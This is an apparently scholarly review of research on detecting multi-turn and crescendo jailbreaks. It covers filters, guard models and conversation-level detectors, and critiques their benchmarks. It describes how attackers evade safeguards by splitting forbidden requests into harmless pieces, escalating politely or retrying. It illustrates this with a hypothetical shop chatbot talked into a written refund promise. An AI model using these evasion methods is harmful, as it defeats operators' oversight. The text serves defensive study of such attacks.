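Better lists and weights could repair some of these failures. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that one limit would remain even if a filter judged every text correctly. They describe a filter by the set P of texts that it permits. If a text belongs to P, the filter passes it on, and otherwise the filter substitutes something harmless, such as a refusal. But a forbidden text w can consist entirely of permitted pieces:

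w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where every piece e belongs to P and w does not

A user can get prohibited text past a filter by requesting it in pieces and assembling them elsewhere. A filter that judges each piece separately passes all of them because it doesn't check how they fit together. The operator can't simply ban the pieces, because honest users need them too. In the extreme case, the pieces are single letters, and a chatbot that couldn't output letters would be useless.

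This applies to keyword filters and to far more capable detectors, because the argument holds even if the filter judges every piece correctly. It does depend on assumptions about the user, which Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, discuss in a later version. The user has to know the structure and which requests will produce the pieces, and has to collect the pieces in separate contexts, such as different sessions or accounts, so that the filter never receives them together.

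Glukhov and colleagues concede that these assumptions can be strong. Someone who assembles a forbidden text from single letters must already know the text, so they learn nothing from the chatbot. The argument matters when the pieces contain information the user lacks and are easy to assemble. They suggest that an operator who needs a guarantee could restrict the model to texts approved in advance, but this would make the chatbot much less useful. Even then, the operator would have to check every combination of approved texts, which could be impractical.

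Unlike this threat, a crescendo attack still has to end in a forbidden reply, which an output filter could block, as Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) point out about gradual jailbreaks in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Otto's note in turn 10 is such a reply. The second customer couldn't get the same benefit by assembling a note from Otto's harmless sentences, because the note is only worth something if it comes from the shop, whereas dangerous information is equally dangerous whoever puts it together.

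The argument shows that an operator can't rule out misuse by checking pieces individually. It doesn't show that crescendo attacks are undetectable, or how many of them a filter will catch.

The argument is weaker for conversation-level detectors. In *Position*, Glukhov and colleagues briefly consider "global" methods that take several inputs and outputs into account, and they say that these would remain vulnerable. This is convincing if the user spreads the pieces over several accounts or several companies' models. But if all the pieces are in one conversation, the detector receives them together, and one of the argument's premises no longer holds. The detector may still fail, because the user can withhold the structure, but failure is not inevitable.

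Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested detectors in this situation, but with AI agents instead of chatbots. They used 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 innocent-looking requests, and 583 benign counterparts. A language model wrote the agent's side of each record and simulated the results of its tools. Detectors that could read the record so far and judged the agent's actions reached a ROC-AUC of 0.95. At least in these simulated records, the split requests left enough evidence for a detector to tell most harmful tasks from benign ones.

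The detectors did much worse on timing. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first alarm came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the overall goal was complete. An alarm before that period interrupts someone who hasn't yet done anything harmful, and one after it can't undo the damage. The period lasted a median of 10 messages, yet every detector performed poorly on the split tasks by this measure.

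An operator could instead limit how much any series of replies gives away. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* measures this as the increase in an attacker's confidence in a forbidden answer, and it describes a defence that returns the real reply only some of the time and a blank otherwise. The probability t of a real reply is

t = permitted leakage per question / largest possible leakage per question

with a maximum of 1. If the worst question could leak 0.5 units and the operator permits 0.1, then t is 0.2, and the chatbot answers one question in five. Honest users receive the same blanks, so they lose 80% of the value of those replies. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general trade-off for defences of this kind. The loss is hardest to avoid when honest users want the same knowledge as attackers, as in medicine and security work.

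*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a separate limit on filters that run much faster than the model they protect. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent source. The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic problems that take a set amount of computing time to solve. Roughly, the filter fails because it doesn't have time to solve a puzzle that the model can solve.

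A keyword filter is much faster than any language model, so the theorem covers it. But the researchers had to construct the model for their proof, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. The result rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but a shop can learn very little from it about customers who write ordinary English about a scratched table.

### What patterns do well

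A keyword filter can be worth running even if it misses some attacks. Checking patterns takes very little compute and gives the same result for the same text every time. An operator can look up which pattern caused an alarm. An attacker also can't change how a pattern behaves by writing instructions to it, as they might with a guard model that follows instructions.

*The Mirror Design Pattern* gives the strongest result for pattern matching on single messages. Corll trained a simple classifier to weight sequences of three to five characters, rather than writing a list by hand. These sequences can survive disguises that break up whole words. For each type of attack and each language, Corll matched the attacks with benign texts of similar length, topic and format, so that the classifier couldn't rely on those features to tell them apart.

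The classifier caught 95.97% of the attacks in a test of 524 prompts, and its F1 of 92.07% implies a precision of about 88%. It took less than a millisecond per prompt. Prompt Guard 2, a small guard model from Meta, caught 44.35% of the same attacks and typically took 49 milliseconds.

That comparison probably favors the patterns. Corll's attack class covers attempts to take control of the model, such as overriding its instructions or reassigning its role, but not requests that are merely harmful. Corll used this definition to select both the training and test data, while Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 separately. The classifier also still has a known weakness with texts that quote or discuss an attack. The result still shows that carefully chosen patterns can be a useful first check for explicit takeovers, including some persona hijackings.

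Contamination can make such scores look better than they are. In an earlier version of the data, Corll found an 18.6% overlap between the comparison training set and the test set, and a 7% overlap between the first version of the matched set and the test set. After that, Corll set the test examples aside first and checked before every run that none were in the training data.

### Adding up the evidence across a conversation

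Pattern filters can also combine evidence from several messages. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proposes a formula for doing this without calling a language model. The formula runs in a proxy, a program that passes messages between the chatbot application and the model.

The filter first scores each message by adding the weights of the pattern categories that match, up to a maximum of 1. The default weights are 0.5 for confusing the model about its role, 0.4 for planting instructions to use later, 0.3 for claiming that someone has given permission, and 0.3 for probing whether the model will break a rule. The filter then calculates a score for the conversation:

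score = peak + 0.45 × (matching messages / all messages) + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + bonuses

The peak is the highest single-message score. "Categories" is the number of different categories that matched anywhere, and the third term is zero if nothing matched. The proxy caps the total at 1 and blocks the request at 0.7 or more.

A plain average doesn't work here because it ignores persistence. Whether a user sends one message that scores 0.5 or 20 of them, the average is 0.5, and the filter never reaches its threshold. Giving more weight to recent messages doesn't help, since any weighted average of equal scores is the same score. With Corll's formula, four messages that each score 0.5 in the same category give 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, and the proxy blocks the request.

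The formula would also help with the reworded persona hijacking. With the shop's weights, the customer's four messages score 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.3. Their average is 0.175, and none reaches 0.7. The peak is 0.4, half the messages match, and they match two categories, so the conversation scores 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.775.

The language learner from the earlier table would also score 0.775 if she sent four messages in all, because she gives Otto the role of a shop assistant and later asks it to stay in that role. The formula only combines what the patterns find, so it can't correct for a pattern that matches innocent requests.

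The filter adds a bonus of 0.2 if the scores have risen with each of the last three messages. It adds a bonus of 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of longer user messages are nearly identical, because many attackers retry the same request. The second bonus needs no list of suspicious words and reaches the threshold by itself. On a support desk, it can also flag a customer who pastes the same complaint four times after getting no useful answer.

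### The test, and what it means for crescendo attacks

Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations. It caught 534 of 588 attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and flagged 121 of 10,066 benign conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.20%. Precision was 81.5%.

Almost all the benign conversations came from WildChat, the collection of real users' conversations. Corll kept only those in which every turn was labelled non-toxic, which probably removed some of the harder cases. All 121 false alarms came from the WildChat conversations, including role-play, discussions of what AI can do, and fiction with authority figures. The false alarm rate is probably higher on unselected conversations.

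Another 60 conversations each contained one attack sentence among harmless messages. Corll labelled them benign to check that an isolated suspicious phrase wouldn't trigger a block, and the filter flagged none of them. An operator who counts every attempt as a jailbreak would count at least some of these as misses.

The attacks were largely artificial. Corll wrote 9 by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences in WildJailbreak, a public collection of single attack prompts. Of those 579, 179 repeat one category of attack, 300 combine several, and 100 start harmless and become more explicit. Corll had sorted the source sentences by the filter's own categories, so the test favours the kind of wording the patterns cover. In a crescendo attack, the attacker responds to the chatbot's previous answer, but none of these conversations were written that way.

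The result also depended on the persistence factor (0.45 in the formula), which Corll varied using the same conversations that provided the final figures. Between 0.375 and 0.4, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Recall jumped because many of the assembled attacks match a category with a weight of 0.3 in every message, so they score exactly 0.7 at a factor of 0.4. Real attackers are unlikely to be so uniform, so an operator shouldn't expect the same jump.

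The paper's explanation for the missed attacks is also puzzling. Corll attributes 39 of the 54 misses to conversations that used only one category with a weight of 0.3. But if every message matched, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, which is above the threshold. Either the patterns failed to match some messages in these conversations, or the explanation is wrong. Harmless opening messages lowered the scores of the other 15.

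Corll also tried the formula on SafeMTData, a set of crescendo-style attacks. It caught none of them, and neither did an average that gives more weight to later messages. Corll reports excluding this set from the main results because the attacks use innocuous language and contain none of the phrases the patterns cover. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of prompt injection, but it means the 90.8% recall can't be used to estimate recall on crescendo attacks.

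The bonus for rising scores doesn't change this, although Corll presents it as a way to capture the escalation in a crescendo. The bonus measures whether suspicious phrases become more frequent from message to message. In the second shop conversation, the requests escalate while the wording stays polite, and the messages score 0, 0, 0.2, 0 and 0. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.45 × 1/5 = 0.29. Without the word "exception", the conversation would score zero, and no threshold could separate it from one where a customer asks about delivery.

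## Tests of one message against the full history

A detector that responds to meaning might handle the second shop customer's crescendo better than a pattern filter, and her earlier messages might help it. Researchers can measure how much earlier messages help by keeping a detector fixed and changing only how much of the conversation it receives.

### Why only the input should change

A test can isolate the effect of earlier messages by running one detector, with one threshold, on the same conversations twice, first message by message and then with the earlier messages included. If a conversation-level detector from one company catches more attacks than a single-message detector from another, the two probably also differ in size, training data and threshold, and any of these could explain the gap.

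Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the attacks that such a test should reveal. They write g for a risk score based on the current turn alone and G for a score that also takes the history into account. A harmful conversation belongs to this class if

highest g < τ and highest G ≥ θ

where τ and θ are the alarm thresholds for the two scores. In other words, no single turn looks dangerous enough to raise an alarm, but some turn does once the detector knows what came before it.

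Conversation length can still bias the comparison. Mishra and colleagues point out that in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, every gradual attack has three user messages and every conversation in the comparison group has one. A rule that counts messages and ignores their text therefore reaches a ROC-AUC of 1.0. A detector with access to the full history could also learn to rely on message count, and its advantage over a single-message detector would look like a benefit of context.

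### A detector based on distances

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* describes a detector close to this design, called JDPI (Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference). JDPI uses a small language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates on a map. The researchers trained this model on pairs of labelled examples until it placed harmful texts close together, benign texts close together, and the two groups far apart.

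They then sorted the harmful examples into clusters and took the centre of each cluster as a harmful prototype. They made benign prototypes in the same way. To score a new text, JDPI measures the distance h to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance b to the nearest benign one:

score = e^(−h/T) / (e^(−h/T) + e^(−b/T))

The setting T controls how strongly the score responds to the difference between a text's distances to the nearest harmful and nearest benign prototypes. If the distances are equal, the score is 0.5. With T set to 0.3, a text that is 0.2 from the nearest harmful prototype and 0.5 from the nearest benign one scores 0.73. The final version of JDPI in this test raised an alarm at 0.60, so it would flag that text.

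The test used 896 conversations, 568 attacks and 328 benign, from those that Gibbs and colleagues built by splitting encoded requests across several messages. JDPI received only the users' messages. It scored each message alone in the first run and together with all the user's earlier messages in the second. In both runs, it flagged a conversation if any score was above the threshold.

| | Current message only | With the user's earlier messages |
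|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.23% | 89.29% |
| False-positive rate | 51.22% (168 of 328) | 21.95% (72 of 328) |
| Missed attacks | 6.34% (36 of 568) | 4.23% (24 of 568) |

JDPI made 108 fewer errors when it saw the full history instead of a single message. Of those, 96 were false alarms and 12 were missed attacks, so the history mainly helped it avoid flagging innocent users.

On the 168 ordinary benign conversations, false alarms fell from 48 without the history to zero with it. A first message has no history, so JDPI received the same text for it in both runs. All 48 false alarms must have come from later messages that looked suspicious only out of context. The other 160 benign conversations were hard negatives, with harmful or toxic words but a harmless purpose. JDPI flagged 120 of these without the history and 72 with it.

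The researchers repeated the test at five stages of a further round of training. Using the full history raised accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points and reduced false alarms at every stage. Missed attacks fell at three stages but rose at two, so the small drop in missed attacks in the table is less reliable than the large drop in false alarms.

Some of the benefit may come from how the researchers chose JDPI's settings. They used a separate set of requests, each written as one complete prompt, and a user's accumulated messages resemble such a prompt more than a single fragment does. JDPI also did not process the chatbot's replies, which is another reason for caution in applying the result to crescendo attacks.

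### The classifier that flagged everything

The baseline detector mentioned earlier was an ordinary classifier that used the same embeddings as JDPI. It flagged every conversation, both with and without the history, so its recall was perfect but its alarms didn't distinguish attacks from other conversations. If one in a thousand of the furniture shop's conversations were an attack, this detector's precision would be 0.1%, and staff would still have to review every conversation to find the attacks.

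The classifier could tell attacks from benign requests when it read complete prompts, missing only 1.23% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 10.67% of the benign requests. Its threshold was set using complete prompts, and in the replayed conversations at least one input from every benign user scored above it.

At the fourth stage of training, the classifier did much better with the history, missing 1.94% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 30.49%. It was also more accurate than JDPI at that stage. The final result of 63% accuracy with and without the history therefore doesn't show that context was useless to the classifier, since a badly placed threshold can hide any benefit.

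### Guard models without retraining

The researchers adapted JDPI to the kind of data they tested it on, but many operators use a guard model as its developer released it. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tested Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, without adapting it. The test compared the 149 successful automated crescendos with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat.

| What Llama Guard 3 read at once | ROC-AUC |
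|---|---|
| One user message | 0.14 |
| Up to three user messages | 0.15 |
| All user messages | 0.19 |

These results are below 0.5, which is chance, so the guard model usually gave a crescendo a lower risk score than a real user's conversation. Reading all the messages hardly changed this. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the WildChat conversations, the model caught none of the crescendos in any of the three settings.

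Llama Guard can normally process the chatbot's replies too, though the researchers withheld them to test detection before the chatbot answers. They caution against treating the scores as evidence of a general weakness in the guard model. But the test shows that giving a detector more of the user's messages from a crescendo attack may help very little.

*PsychoPass* (2026) reports a slightly more favourable result for Llama Guard 4. Given six turns of each conversation, the model had a ROC-AUC of 0.575 and a recall of 24.2%. With the last turn removed, these fell to 0.522 and 15.9%. But the last turn may well be the most harmful, so the drop doesn't show that the model used the earlier turns. A better test of context would keep the last turn and remove the first.

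Results for other unchanged detectors also conflict. Microsoft reports that a longer window helped its existing detectors against crescendos, while a detector in the gradient study did worse with more context on one model and slightly better on another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecGuard* that extra text may not be enough because guard models don't base their verdicts on how turns relate in time, even when they receive the full history. An operator could check this by shuffling the earlier messages. If a guard model gives a crescendo nearly the same score in any order, it isn't using the escalation.

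### Compressing a conversation into one prompt

Reading the whole history also takes more computation, because a live detector has to process a longer text after each new message. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, tries to reduce this computation by turning a conversation into a single prompt for a guard model. The method copies the user's messages word for word, leaves out the chatbot's replies, and formats the messages as a list with hyphens, a numbered list or lines of Python code.

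For the customer with the scratched table, the guard model would receive only her five requests. In the fourth, she asks Otto to apply its list to her order, and in the fifth, she asks it to restate "this", but neither Otto's list nor its opinion would appear. The guard model also couldn't detect the change from "may sometimes" to "will", which happens entirely in Otto's replies. Kim drops the replies on the grounds that attackers express their intent mainly in their own messages, but acknowledges that a guard model may then miss a chatbot that has begun to comply.

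Kim trained several versions of three guard models on 779 conversations, with one version of each model using the full text and the others using a compressed format. The main test contained 2,037 dialogues from SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks that includes role-play and gradual escalation. The table gives the average recall over three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python code |
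|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (NVIDIA) | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Qwen3Guard with hyphens gave the best compressed result. It caught 93.8% of the attacks and processed an average of 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231, or 94.6% fewer. The other two guard models lost recall in every compressed format.

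Qwen3Guard's recall fell to 33.6% when numbers replaced the hyphens, although the messages stayed the same, so a difference in available context can't explain the drop. Its score on full conversations is also odd, because all three training runs produced exactly 54.9%, while every other combination of model and format varied between runs. If training on full conversations had no effect on Qwen3Guard, the 39-point gain from compression is partly a comparison between a trained and an untrained model.

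The main test reports recall but no false-positive rate, so it couldn't identify a guard model that flags everything, whereas the JDPI comparison did. Kim measured false positives on a smaller set that included 93 benign conversations, and Llama Guard with hyphens wrongly flagged about 1% of them. There is no such figure for the Qwen3Guard version that reached 93.8%, and an operator would need one before using it, even if it costs little to run.

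Compression also cut the text needed for training 93-fold, from 15.7 million tokens to 169,000. The total for full conversations is large because Kim includes each conversation at every stage, first with one turn, then with two, and so on, and counts the tokens used to generate any missing replies. This total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. A shop with stored logs already has Otto's replies, so its reduction would be closer to 50-fold.

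### Escalation or repeated tries

A long conversation may help an attacker simply by allowing more attempts. According to Corll, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* that multi-turn jailbreaks are roughly equivalent to repeating single-turn attacks. Corll gives this curve for their success:

S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck)

S(k) is the share of attacks that have succeeded after k tries. A is the ceiling that the share approaches, B is the distance between the ceiling and the starting point, and c sets how fast the curve rises. With the invented values A = B = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the curve gives the following results.

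| Tries | Attacks that have succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 10 | 70% |

Retrying alone can produce these numbers, even if earlier tries don't make later ones more likely to succeed. Suppose the chatbot always refuses 30% of the forbidden requests, and each try at any of the others has a 39% chance of success. The first try then succeeds for 0.7 × 39%, or about 27%, of all requests. The second has the same 39% chance with the vulnerable requests that remain, which adds about 17 percentage points, and the third adds about 10.

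If most multi-turn attacks work this way, a detector should count how often a user tries again and give less weight to whether the requests escalate. Corll draws this conclusion, so the scoring formula described earlier gives a much larger bonus for near-identical messages than for rising scores. The filter measures the similarity of two messages by dividing the number of three-word sequences they share by the total number of distinct sequences across the two. If each message has 30 and they share 22, the similarity is 22/38, or 0.58, above the filter's limit of 0.5.

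Such a counter takes little compute but can easily miss attacks. The customer who invented Margit asks for his refund again in different words, and the customer with the scratched table never repeats a request. The filter also ignores messages shorter than 20 tokens, which would exclude many messages to a support desk.

Corll's own test suggests that crescendos don't usually repeat messages nearly verbatim. The formula missed every crescendo-style attack in SafeMTData. Since the repetition bonus alone triggers a block, those attacks can't have contained the required run of similar messages. They may still have contained retries that were reworded too much for the filter to detect.

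The curve can't distinguish retrying from escalation, because the share of attacks that have succeeded by a given turn can never fall, whatever causes the successes. The chance of success at each new turn is more informative. If attackers are only retrying, that chance should stay about the same for the requests that are still vulnerable. If success depends on escalation, the chance should be low at first and rise as the chatbot's replies accumulate.

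Researchers could also send the last message of a successful attack in a new session. If the message was just another retry, it should work about as often there as it did in the conversation, but if it depends on earlier replies, it should usually fail. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute many multi-turn failures to the accumulated history in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, which favours the escalation account for those cases.

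A fair comparison would also give both kinds of attacker the same number of attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one method may outperform another simply because it has a larger search budget. Ten messages in one conversation should therefore be compared with ten separate attempts, not one.

Both accounts can apply to the same attack. The automated crescendos in the gradient study could backtrack up to ten times, each time dropping a failed message and trying a different one from the same point. The history of a successful conversation with three user messages may therefore leave out several failed attempts. A detector that checks only this history would find a smooth escalation, and the operator could count the retries only if the service also kept the discarded messages.

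## Detectors built to follow a whole conversation

A guard model can receive every user message in a crescendo attack and still give the conversation a low risk score, as Llama Guard 3 did. In 2026, several research groups published systems that try to follow a whole conversation. Hu and colleagues at Zscaler built a detector that estimates a single probability that a conversation is a jailbreak. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to flag an attack before the chatbot complies. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains a chatbot to write a private assessment of the user's intentions before each reply. *PsychoPass* treats each message as a point on a map and measures the path between the points.

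### How Zscaler's detector works

The detector has two stages. In the first, a small language model called Multilingual E5 processes each turn separately. It adds a marker for the speaker, cuts the turn off after 256 tokens, and produces an embedding of 768 numbers that summarises the turn, as well as an embedding for every token.

A second network relates the turns to one another. It tags each summary with its speaker and its place in the conversation, then applies attention, the operation language models use to adjust the numbers for one part of a text based on the other parts. When the customer with the scratched table asks Otto to restate "this", the opinion Otto gave one turn earlier can change the summary of her request. The network also applies attention from the summaries to the individual tokens, so it can recover a detail that a summary has lost, such as the word "may" in an earlier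 reply. Each of its four layers applies both kinds of attention.

Finally, the network combines the turns into one embedding, with more weight on some turns than on others, and computes two scores from it, j for a jailbreak and s for a safe conversation:

probability of a jailbreak = e^j / (e^j + e^s)

If j is 2 and s is 0, the probability is 0.88. The detector raises an alarm at 0.5 or more.

Hu and colleagues leave out the chatbot's last reply when they score a conversation. In the table customer's case, the detector would receive turns 1 to 9 but not the written promise in turn 10, so an operator could run it before the chatbot answers. The operator could also store the embeddings of earlier turns and compute embeddings only for the new message, although the second network would have to run again each time.

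Splitting the work this way reduces computation. Attention compares every token with every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, and processing it as one text takes about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Processing the turns separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the second network adds about 154,000 per layer. Hu and colleagues don't report running times, so it is unknown how much time this saves in practice. The detector also discards everything beyond 256 tokens in a turn and everything before the latest 24 turns.

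### The test on 14,038 conversations

The test collection contains 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 benign conversations, with a median length of eight turns. Hu and colleagues compared their detector with three Claude models and with Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger open model from Meta, which they used in three ways.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
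| Llama 3.3, three questions about the full conversation, majority decides | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3, the same questions, any "yes" raises an alarm | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Zscaler's detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Zscaler's detector missed about 465 attack conversations and wrongly flagged 231 benign ones. Opus 4.7 missed about 1,270 and wrongly flagged about 475. The paper reports an F1 difference of 0.07, but its F1 for Opus, 0.869, doesn't match the recall and precision in the same table. Those give 0.840, so the difference should be about 0.10.

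The comparison was uneven, though. Zscaler's detector was trained on labelled conversations, so it had also learned how the datasets label borderline cases, such as attacks the chatbot refused. The Claude models had no such training, and the paper doesn't include the instructions they received. The result shows that a small specialised model can beat a large general one on the kind of data it was trained for.

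Hu and colleagues attribute the three-question method's low scores to a lack of reasoning about the whole conversation. But the method gave Llama 3.3 the whole conversation, and with a majority vote it scored almost the same as when it gave the model only the last four turns. The scores were more likely low because the model made little use of the extra turns.

They also removed parts of their own detector to find out what each contributed.

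| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete detector | 92.06% | 2.82% |
| Without attention to individual tokens | 90.76% | 5.08% |
| Without attention between turns | 78.30% | 2.96% |
| Simple average of the turn summaries | 75.56% | 4.62% |

Averaging ignores the order of the turns and gives each the same weight, so nine harmless turns can mask one harmful one. This version still caught three quarters of the attacks, and its error rates are close to those of Opus 4.7. Most attacks in this collection apparently differ from the benign conversations in what the turns contain, whatever their order. That is worrying for an operator who mainly wants to catch crescendos like the table customer's, in which no turn stands out.

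The number of layers mattered less. Recall ranged from 89.8% to 92.1% across versions with one to five layers, and it didn't rise steadily with each added layer. The four-layer version did best. Hu and colleagues compared the versions on the test collection itself, so the headline figures are probably slightly optimistic.

They also examined which turns received the most attention from the detector in 500 jailbreaks and 500 benign conversations. In the jailbreaks, attention shifted towards later turns, especially the user's. At turn 21, token-level attention was about 16 times as high as in benign conversations. They interpret this as a sign that the detector learned to recognise escalation. Conversation length could explain some of this difference, because an eight-turn conversation has no turn 21, and the paper doesn't state that the two groups had similar lengths.

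### How far the result might generalise

The paper calls its test "out-of-distribution", meaning that the test conversations should differ in kind from the training conversations. This is doubtful for the benign conversations, because 6,665 of the 8,182 in the test (81%) come from UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OpenAssistant, which also supplied ordinary conversations for training. Of the 5,856 attacks, 3,211 (55%) are synthetic conversations made for the project, and many of these follow strategies that the training set also covers.

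Hu and colleagues used exact-text matching to remove overlap with the training set, which catches copies but misses paraphrases. A generator that follows one procedure can write two conversations with no sentence in common, and a detector may still detect both by their style. A stronger test would leave a whole source or strategy out of training and then measure recall on it.

The paper doesn't give results by source either, so its overall figures could hide a serious weakness. The collection has 469 attacks that end by asking the chatbot to turn a harmless discussion into something harmful, which is the pattern closest to the table customer's. The detector could have missed nearly all of them and still had an overall recall of 92.1%. Similarly, if all 231 false alarms came from the 666 conversations labelled as hard negatives, it would have flagged more than a third of them.

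All four authors work for Zscaler, a security company that benefits when its detector beats a well-known model. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is another reason for an independent test on conversations from a source that wasn't used to build the detector. The reported precision of 95.9% also depends on the share of attacks in the collection, which is 42% of conversations.

### SafeDream's lead time

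Zscaler's test scores each conversation once, at its end. Yan and colleagues instead measure how early an alarm comes. They count in exchanges, each consisting of a user message and the chatbot's reply. The compliance point c is the first exchange in which the chatbot's reply is harmful, and t is the exchange in which the detector first raises an alarm:

lead = c − t

If Otto's written promise in the fifth exchange is the compliance point, an alarm in the fourth exchange has a lead of 1 and an alarm in the sixth has a lead of −1. SafeDream scores the user's message before the chatbot answers, so the operator could stop the harmful reply even with a lead of 0. A positive lead gives the operator more time, for example to bring in a member of staff.

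Lead time means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flagged every conversation at the first message would have the longest possible lead. The average can also mislead. If one alarm comes four exchanges early and two come half an exchange late, the average lead is still one exchange. An attack that the detector misses has no alarm time, but the formula in the paper averages over all attacks, and the paper doesn't explain how to count missed ones.

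Identifying the compliance point requires judgement. Otto writes in the fourth exchange that the customer's case "appears to qualify". If that already counts as compliance, an alarm in the same exchange has a lead of 0 rather than 1. Yan and colleagues ran three automated classifiers on each reply and counted it as harmful if at least two flagged it. They then repeated the calculation with other rules for their main collection, XGuard-Train.

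| Classifiers that must call a reply harmful | SafeDream's average lead |
|---|---|
| Any one of three | −1.53 |
| At least two | 1.11 |
| All three | 1.54 |

SafeDream warned earlier than the compared methods under every rule. But under the strictest view of harm, its average alarm came one and a half exchanges after the first harmful reply. The first two rules differ by more than two and a half exchanges, which is large because conversations in this collection last only about five. The claim that SafeDream warns more than one exchange ahead depends on accepting the majority vote.

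### How SafeDream makes its prediction

After each user message, SafeDream takes the chatbot's activations from one layer, a list of 3,584 numbers. It measures them along five directions that earlier research had linked to refusals, then appends 64 learned numbers. The resulting 69 numbers are the conversation's "safety state", which a small network converts into a risk r between 0 and 1.

The risk after a single message is often too weak to justify an alarm, so SafeDream keeps a running total. It first converts the risk to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), and subtracts k, the average log-odds in benign conversations:

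new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + log-odds − k)

The total grows while the risk stays above its usual level and shrinks when the risk drops. The next table uses invented risks with k = −1 and an alarm threshold of 3.

| Exchange | Risk | Log-odds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 3.15 |

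The alarm comes in the fourth exchange, although no single risk exceeds 0.6. In a benign conversation with risks that alternate between 0.3 and 0.2, the total would never exceed 0.15.

When the running total is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream tries to detect an attack earlier by simulating how the conversation might continue. It uses a second small network, trained to predict the next safety state from the earlier states and a new user message. SafeDream simulates eight continuations of three exchanges each with messages drawn at random from attacks in the training data, and another eight with benign messages. If the attack messages increase the total much more than the benign ones do, SafeDream raises the alarm at once. In the example, this could happen in the third exchange.

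The simulation estimates how the chatbot would respond to an attack, whether or not this user is planning one. An innocent user who has brought the chatbot to a vulnerable point could therefore trigger a false alarm. The comparison with benign messages reduces this risk somewhat. When SafeDream simulated only attacks, its false-positive rate on XGuard-Train rose from 7.9% to 25.6%. Without any simulation, its average lead fell from 1.11 to 0.53 exchanges. Without the running total, its lead increased to 1.49 exchanges, but it wrongly flagged 13.8% of benign conversations.

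### Benign conversations on the same topics

Yan and colleagues, like Corll, matched attacks with benign texts so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic. They took the topic of each attack from its first message and had GPT-4o write a benign conversation about it with a similar number of exchanges. Matching the number of exchanges also makes it harder for a detector to rely on length.

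The benign and attack conversations may differ in style as well as in how they develop, because GPT-4o wrote the benign ones and other systems produced the attacks. Yan and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that only the development of the conversation separates the two groups. They also replaced every benign conversation in which a classifier labeled any reply harmful, which probably removed some of the most useful hard negatives.

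The SafeDream paper tests whether the detector uses the order of the exchanges. Shuffling them lowered its ROC-AUC on XGuard-Train from 0.908 to 0.633, so it clearly does. A version that processed each exchange separately scored 0.517, close to chance, and the paper concludes that separate exchanges don't contain enough evidence. But SelfDefend, a single-message guard model, reached 0.818 on the same collection, so the low score probably has more to do with the particular numbers SafeDream extracts than with the messages.

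| Test collection | Recall | False-positive rate | ROC-AUC | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 0.908 | 1.11 |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 0.912 | 1.20 |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 0.915 | 1.06 |

The crescendo-style attacks that Corll's pattern filter missed completely came from SafeMTData, so SafeDream's result on that collection suggests that such attacks leave evidence beyond suspicious phrases. For each collection, Yan and colleagues trained SafeDream on four fifths of the conversations and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set. The training and test attacks therefore always came from the same source.

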